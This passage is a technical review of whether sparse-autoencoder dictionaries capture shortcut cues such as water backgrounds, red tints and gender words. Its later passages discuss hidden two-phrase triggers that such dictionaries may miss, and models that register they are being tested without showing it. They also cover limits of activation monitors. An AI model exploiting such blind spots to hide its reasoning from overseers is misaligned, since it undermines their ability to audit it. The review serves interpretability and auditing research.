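End-to-end training is also less exposed to this problem. Its loss does become insensitive to small errors when the model is confident: if a small reconstruction error changes the difference between two logits by $\Delta$, the KL divergence is about $\tfrac{1}{2}p(1-p)\Delta^2$. (Zaher and colleagues describe the general form of this output-based distance and leave training with it for future work.) But a missing feature causes a larger error. If the reconstruction sets the background $b$ to zero, the divergence from the original prediction is about 0.10 on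 a matching image and 1.01 on a mismatched one, a ratio of 10 rather than 109. Because the loss measures divergence from the model's own prediction, it penalises losing the shortcut even on images where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer.

### Saturation and redundant cues

Using the class logit solves the problem of confidence, but a logit's gradient can vanish for other reasons. Suppose the waterbird logit is $5\min(1, s + b)$, where $s$ is now 1 if the bird's shape is present, $b$ is 1 if the water is present, and each is 0 otherwise. When both are present, a small change in either one doesn't affect the logit, so both gradients are zero. Removing the water completely doesn't change the logit either, because the shape is enough to keep it at 5. But in a picture of water with no recognisable bird, the water alone raises the logit from 0 to 5.

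Integrated gradients, one of the attribution methods that work with PRCA, handles this better. It averages the gradient along a path from an empty input to the real one. In the example, the gradient is 5 over the first half of the path and zero over the second, so the shape and the water each receive 2.5.

Language models may have similar flat regions. When Lee and Heimersheim moved an activation in GPT-2 small in the direction of an SAE's error, the model's output hardly changed at first, then changed roughly in proportion to the distance. Olmo and colleagues list such regions as a limitation of their method, because a gradient measured inside one doesn't show how the output changes beyond it. In their tests, though, gradients predicted the effects of moderate changes much better than length did, especially in later layers.

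### Positions, signs and inputs

An auditor can also measure relevance in the wrong place. If she scores only the patches inside the bird's outline, every water patch gets a weight of zero, even if the model relies on it heavily. Scoring the whole image is safer but can fail at a late layer of a transformer. By then, attention may have copied the information about water to the summary token, so changing the water patches no longer affects the output. The auditor would need to include the summary token or measure at an earlier layer.

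DRSA sets negative relevance to zero, which removes cues that count against the class under study, such as water for the landbird logit. An auditor who analysed only that logit could miss why the model gets landbirds on water wrong, but if she analysed the waterbird logit, she would see the same water as positive evidence. PRCA keeps negative values but averages them with positive ones, so a cue that adds 3 to a class score in half the images and subtracts 3 in the other half has an average relevance of zero. The g-SAE avoids both problems by taking absolute values.

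No choice of sign or position helps find a cue that does not affect the model's output in the sample. Braun and colleagues define a feature as functionally important if it helps explain the model's behaviour on the training distribution. A hidden trigger that requires two phrases together may have no effect on texts that contain only one of them. The model might still represent each phrase, and an ordinary SAE could learn a latent for it, but a loss based on predictions does not reward learning one.

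Relevance to the next output can also be the wrong criterion for an audit. Suppose that a language model represents that it is probably being tested, but this doesn't change the next word. An auditor would want a latent for this representation, but the gradient of the next token's loss would give it a low score. End-to-end training does somewhat better, because the reconstructions pass through later attention layers and can change predictions further on in the same text. If the representation affects the model's behavior only in some other conversation, the end-to-end loss misses it too, and the dictionary will learn the latent only if it improves the reconstruction of the activations.

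## Tests on models with known shortcuts

Researchers can test whether dictionaries miss shortcuts by training one on a model known to use a particular cue as a shortcut. They check whether a latent fires when the cue is present, then remove that latent and see whether the model stops relying on the cue. Both checks are necessary. If the cue is water, for example, a latent can detect water that the classifier doesn't use, and removing a large group of latents can make the classifier rely less on water even if none of them represents water specifically.

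### A red tint in skin-lesion images

CLIP models learn to match images with captions. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries for several CLIP models, including WhyLesion-CLIP, a version for skin lesions. They used images from three releases of ISIC, a public collection of skin-lesion photographs, to train that dictionary. They also trained a linear classifier on the model's image embeddings to distinguish melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from other lesions.

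The dictionary had 30,000 latents, of which 64 could fire at a time. The paper's main text describes training on the class token alone, which is the summary vector for the whole image. Its appendix gives a loss that also includes the $m$ patches:

$$L = \|u_{cls} - \hat{u}_{cls}\|^2 + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\|u_j - \hat{u}_j\|^2$$

Here $u$ is an activation scaled to length one and $\hat{u}$ is its reconstruction, also scaled to length one. The loss gives the class token as much weight as all the patches together, so in an image with 256 patches, the class token has 256 times the weight of any single patch. This is uncorrected weighting by position, and Dreyer and colleagues did not compare it with an alternative.

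The researchers ranked latents for inspection by multiplying each latent's value by the gradient of the output with respect to that value, which estimates how much the output would change if the latent were zero. Two of the highest-ranked latents responded to a red or pink tint in the background, which made the classifier less likely to predict melanoma. When the researchers made the test images redder, accuracy on melanoma fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, while accuracy on other lesions rose from 68.1% to 82.8%.

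They corrected this by retraining the classifier rather than deleting the latents. Using only non-melanoma images, they averaged the embeddings of those where one of the red latents was strong and subtracted the average of those where it was weak. They then added random positive and negative multiples of this difference to the training embeddings, which made redness a less reliable cue. Reddening the images lowered the retrained classifier's accuracy on melanoma by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 20.6 before retraining.

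This test is the closest of these to a real audit, because the ranking led the researchers to the tint without any labels for it. But reddening a photograph changes the lesion as well as the background, so the test does not isolate a background shortcut. In the retrained classifier, the same latent counted in favour of melanoma. Dreyer and colleagues consider this valid if the latent reflects the colour of the lesion.

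The tint was also common. The latent averaged 1.17, with a standard deviation of 0.65. If those figures cover all the images, it must have fired on at least three-quarters of them, since latent values can't be negative.

### Muting latents with 50 labelled images

An auditor who already suspects that a model relies on a particular cue can label a few images and look for latents that match the labels. Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues tried this in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders* (ESANN conference, April 2026) with ResNet50 and an older network, AlexNet, fine-tuning both on Waterbirds and on ISIC images. In their ISIC data, a coloured bandage appears with 50% of the benign tumours but only 0.5% of the malignant ones, so a classifier can learn to treat a bandage as a sign of a benign tumour.

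For each classifier, they trained a dictionary on the activations just before the output layer, using the classifier's own training images. The loss was the ordinary squared error with an L1 penalty, and the paper mentions no oversampling or loss weights. They then correlated each latent's value with the presence of the cue in the labelled images and set the 1% of latents with the highest correlations to zero. They passed the resulting reconstruction to the unchanged output layer in place of the original activation.

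The table gives accuracy on the worst group with 25 labelled images per group. Deep feature reweighting retrains the last layer using the labelled groups, and group subsampling trains on equal numbers of images from each group.

| Classifier | No correction | Deep feature reweighting | Group subsampling | Muting, two groups labelled | Muting, four groups labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, ISIC | 33.5% | 20.6% | 27.7% | 74.3% | 74.9% |
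| AlexNet, ISIC | 38.6% | 47.0% | 45.2% | 51.6% | 52.8% |
| ResNet50, Waterbirds | 67.9% | 78.4% | 59.0% | 81.8% | 83.3% |
| AlexNet, Waterbirds | 20.2% | 58.4% | 53.1% | 45.6% | 41.2% |

The paper's figure of 50 labelled examples refers to 25 images from each of two groups, such as benign tumours with and without bandages. Labelling only benign tumours saves a lot of work. An auditor would have to look through about 5,000 malignant tumours to find 25 with bandages, but only about 50 benign ones. (For Waterbirds, the paper is inconsistent about whether the two groups were waterbirds or landbirds.)

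Muting worked very well for ResNet50 on ISIC but did worse than both alternatives for AlexNet on Waterbirds. With 200 labels per group, it reached 50.3% on Waterbirds, compared with 72.1% for group subsampling. More labels make it easier to identify the right latents, so the small improvement suggests that the dictionary had not separated the background cleanly from the bird, although Ahsan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

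For ResNet50 on Waterbirds, muting the first latents raised accuracy sharply, and accuracy then stayed about the same until more than 70% of the latents were muted. The paper interprets this as a stable separation between the shortcut and the features that the task needs. Another explanation is that most of the latents were dead or contributed little. The paper doesn't give the dictionary size or the number of dead latents, and its accuracy scores don't show whether any one latent represents water.

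### A latent on the background may not represent it

A latent that fires on a patch of water may represent something else in the image, as with high-norm patches. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, trained a Matryoshka SAE for each layer of a CLIP model on 500 million patches from ImageNet. They used attribution methods to trace a latent's value to the parts of the image that caused it. One latent, which they call "Despair", fired most strongly on a patch of bare floor. The cause was pills spilled elsewhere in the image, and the latent fired only when they appeared with a frowning face.

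Han and colleagues checked the attributions by adding patches of the original image to a blank image, one at a time. The latent's value recovered faster when they started with the patches with the highest attribution than when they started with the patches where the latent fired most strongly.

They also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand. Mismatches between where a latent fired and what caused it were rare before layer 9 but affected about 14% of the latents inspected in layer 22. Because they checked only 100 latents per layer, the true share in layer 22 could plausibly be from 8% to 22%. They also acknowledge that their judgements were subjective.

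Such mismatches make it risky to choose activations by position. A dictionary trained only on background patches could learn latents for the bird, and a rule that drops those patches could remove information about the bird as well as the water. An auditor can find out what a latent represents by changing the picture, for example by pasting the same Waterbirds bird onto land and checking whether the latent still fires.

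Several latents may also together represent one background. In *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026), ordinary SAEs often used different latents for neighbouring patches of the same region. One reason is that their loss treats each patch separately, so rearranging the patches doesn't change it. If four latents each cover part of a lake, muting one could leave most of the water in the reconstruction.

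Mencattini and colleagues propose splitting each patch's latent values into a smooth part $s_i$ and a local part. Their loss includes a penalty proportional to

$$\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\,\|s_i - s_j\|^2$$

where $w_{ij}$ is larger for patches that are neighbours. A second term encourages the local parts of neighbouring patches to differ. This improved the recovery of known concepts in 288 of 300 settings with synthetic data, and it gave latents that matched concepts better in DINOv2. Most of the loss in reconstruction quality was in fine spatial detail. The researchers argue that concepts don't live there, but a small watermark might. The method also needs neighbouring patches in the same batch, so a designer can't shuffle patches individually.

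### Gender in professional biographies

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known test for text. Its method, SHIFT, removes latents that a person judges irrelevant to a classifier's task. The test used Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies labelled by profession and gender. The training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so a classifier could label every training example correctly from gender alone. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

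The classifier was a linear layer on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. Marks and colleagues trained dictionaries at several points in each of the model's layers, with more than half a million latents in total. For each latent, they estimated how much the classifier's loss $m$ would change if the latent's value $a$ were set to zero:

$$\text{effect} \approx -a \cdot \frac{1}{10}\sum_{k=0}^{9} \frac{\partial m}{\partial a}\bigg|_{ka/10}$$

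This is integrated gradients with ten steps.

Only 67 latents had an effect above the researchers' threshold. For each one, they read the texts on which it fired most strongly and looked at which output tokens it affected. They judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession, including some that promoted words associated with women, and set those 55 to zero.

| Classifier | Accuracy on profession | Accuracy on gender | Worst group |
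|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 neurons removed, chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 latents removed, chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Accuracy on gender measures how well the classifier's answers match gender instead of profession, so 50% means it no longer relies on gender. SHIFT came close to 50% without any gender labels. On the worst group, it did better than choosing latents with labels. Marks and colleagues gave up on a version that used individual neurons because they could interpret almost none of the neurons.

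### A shortcut made of common words

Critics of the test later showed that the task is easier than it looks. They removed only the 10 of the 55 latents that came from the dictionary for the embedding layer, where an activation depends only on the token. This gave 85.6% accuracy on profession and 72.3% on the worst group, close to the results of the full method. Removing only the other 45 latents gave 84% and 58.5%.

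The critics also tried a method without a dictionary. They deleted pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the biographies and trained a linear classifier on activations from the first layer. Its accuracy was 93.7% on profession and 89.2% on the worst group, as good as SHIFT with retraining. On the layer that Marks and colleagues had used, the same method reached only 86.5% on profession.

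The critics object to the dataset, not to SHIFT. A dictionary can pass this test with little more than latents for a few words such as "he" and "she", which are among the most common in English. Almost any reasonable sampling rule would include them many thousands of times. They would prefer a test in which the model has to compute the cue, such as separating flattery from correctness in a model that scores answers.

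### Specialised dictionaries on the same task

Muhamed and colleagues repeated the test with dictionaries specialised for biographies. They used five examples from Bias in Bios to retrieve 8 million tokens of related text from the Pile. They then used this text to further train every kind of dictionary that Marks and colleagues had tested. They also ran a harder version that kept only the first 4,096 of each dictionary's 32,768 latents.

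| Dictionaries | Accuracy on gender | Worst group | Worst group after retraining the classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| General, full size | 54.0% | 76.0% | 89.0% |
| Specialised, full size | 53.4% | 88.5% | 89.5% |
| General, cut to an eighth | 68.2% | 48.6% | 57.1% |
| Specialised, cut to an eighth | 52.2% | 78.8% | 88.5% |

With the full-size dictionaries, specialisation improved accuracy on the worst group by 12.5 percentage points. Retraining the classifier reduced this advantage to half a point.

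The comparison may also mix results from two ways of choosing which latents to remove. Muhamed and colleagues describe using gender labels to choose them, trying between 1 and 200 and keeping the number that gave the best accuracy on profession. But their results for the general dictionaries match, to the decimal, those that Marks and colleagues obtained through human judgement. If they copied these figures, the 12.5-point difference reflects the way latents were chosen as well as the dictionaries. When Marks and colleagues used labels to choose latents, they scored 62.9% on the worst group, so the selection method can make a difference of this size.

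The smaller dictionaries give clearer evidence that a dictionary's contents can limit an audit. Removing latents from the smaller general dictionaries left much of the classifier's reliance on gender in place, and retraining the classifier did not fix this. Training these dictionaries further on biographies restored nearly all of the lost performance.

However, the reduced general dictionaries had no further training after losing seven-eighths of their latents. Another 8 million tokens of ordinary text might also have helped them recover. Muhamed and colleagues controlled for this in their physics experiment by training the comparison dictionary further on general text. This test had no such control, so we can't tell how much of the recovery came from the choice of text.

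The specialised dictionaries still have a practical advantage for an auditor. The retrieval step required a few biographies, but an auditor would not have to suspect that gender mattered. At full size, 908 latents in the specialised dictionaries fired above a small threshold, compared with 602 in the general ones, and the additional latents accounted for some effects that had previously been part of the reconstruction error.

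### Ranking latents after training

SHIFT and the search for the red tint use output relevance only after the dictionary is finished, not to choose training activations, set loss weights or decide which latents fire during training. If an auditor chooses the wrong output when ranking the finished latents by their effect, the shortcut's latent may be near the bottom of the list, but it is still in the dictionary, so she can rank them again using another output. If a relevance-weighted loss prevented the latent from forming, she has to train a new dictionary.

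When Dreyer and colleagues ranked latents for ImageNet classes using 500 random images instead of images of each class, their gradient method became much worse at identifying the latents that mattered.

Their formula for matching images with captions shows another weakness. Let $x$ be an image's embedding, $t$ the caption's embedding and $v_j$ latent $j$'s direction in the same space. If a small bias is ignored, a latent's relevance is its value times a positive factor and

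$$\cos(v_j, t) - \cos(x, t)\,\cos(v_j, x)$$

If a shortcut's latent supplies nearly the whole embedding, $v_j$ and $x$ point in almost the same direction, and the two terms nearly cancel. The latent's relevance is then close to zero, because slightly lengthening or shortening an embedding doesn't change its angle with the caption. Removing the latent completely could still change the prediction a lot.

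Filters can also hide rare latents. Dreyer and colleagues studied how interpretable the latents of one general-purpose CLIP model were, but included only the 17,455 of 30,000 that fired on at least 20 images. In a separate search for classification errors, they required at least 10 firings and found 57 spurious correlations. That threshold is sensible for avoiding noise, but it would exclude a shortcut that appeared in only five images.

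Ranking latents cannot reveal a feature that has no latent, but the method used by Marks and colleagues can indicate that one may be missing. They write each activation as the dictionary's reconstruction plus an error, and estimate the effects of both the latents and the error on the output. If the error has a large effect, the classifier may be using something the dictionary missed. They noticed that better dictionaries tended to leave less of the total effect in the error, and suggest that this share could become a measure of dictionary quality.

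That measure would be more useful to an auditor than average reconstruction error. But it doesn't identify the missing feature, and a poorly reconstructed feature that already has a latent would also contribute to it.

### Why these tests favour success

The cues in these tests are much more common than many cues an auditor might worry about. Water is the background in about a quarter of the Waterbirds training images, and bandages appear in half of the images of benign tumours. A dictionary can easily find water backgrounds and still miss a watermark that appears in one image in 10,000.

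The researchers also usually know what they are looking for. Ahsan and colleagues needed images labelled for the cue, and an auditor would have to look through about 250,000 images to find 25 with that watermark. Marks and colleagues didn't use gender labels in SHIFT, but they had built the dataset around gender and could easily recognise gender-related latents. Dreyer and colleagues knew less in advance, although a red tint is easy to see once a ranking has brought up the right latent.

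The classifiers also rely heavily on these cues. In the biographies, gender predicts every training label, so latents for gender will probably rank high, unlike a latent for a rarely active trigger.

A dictionary that passes these tests can represent a common, influential shortcut. Failure is more worrying, because a dictionary that misses an easy cue will probably miss harder ones too.

None of these studies trains dictionaries under several sampling rules and then counts how many have a latent for a known background shortcut. Muhamed and colleagues come closest by changing the text and measuring how well they can remove the gender cue. The earlier comparison of uniform and farthest-point sampling also measured the removal of unwanted cues from text classifiers. Both scores depend on how latents are chosen as well as on what the dictionary contains, so they don't directly measure whether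 it has a latent for the cue.

Waterbirds would be a convenient dataset for the missing experiment, but only if the sampling rule underrepresents water images. Muting already works well for ResNet50 with ordinary sampling, so there is little room to improve. If researchers drew water images a hundredth as often, about 12 of the 1,241 would remain in one pass through the data. They could then test whether the water latent disappears, and whether importance weights or a larger dictionary bring it back.

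### From full explanations to monitoring

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), published on 3 December. The team's main long-term aim had been to break networks down into interpretable components and describe how these produce behaviour. Doing this completely has proved difficult, and the team now gives priority to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

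Monitoring is a large part of that work. Developers can look for misbehaviour in a model's outputs and written reasoning, but newer models can solve more problems without writing their reasoning down. The team therefore wants better monitors that inspect activations directly. Anthropic already uses some in production, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains one language model to describe an activation in words and another to rebuild the activation from the description. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model represented that it was being evaluated but didn't mention it. The descriptions aren't limited to a fixed list of latents, so features don't compete for places in a dictionary.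 But training still rewards accurate reconstruction, so the choice and weighting of activations could affect which features the descriptions mention.
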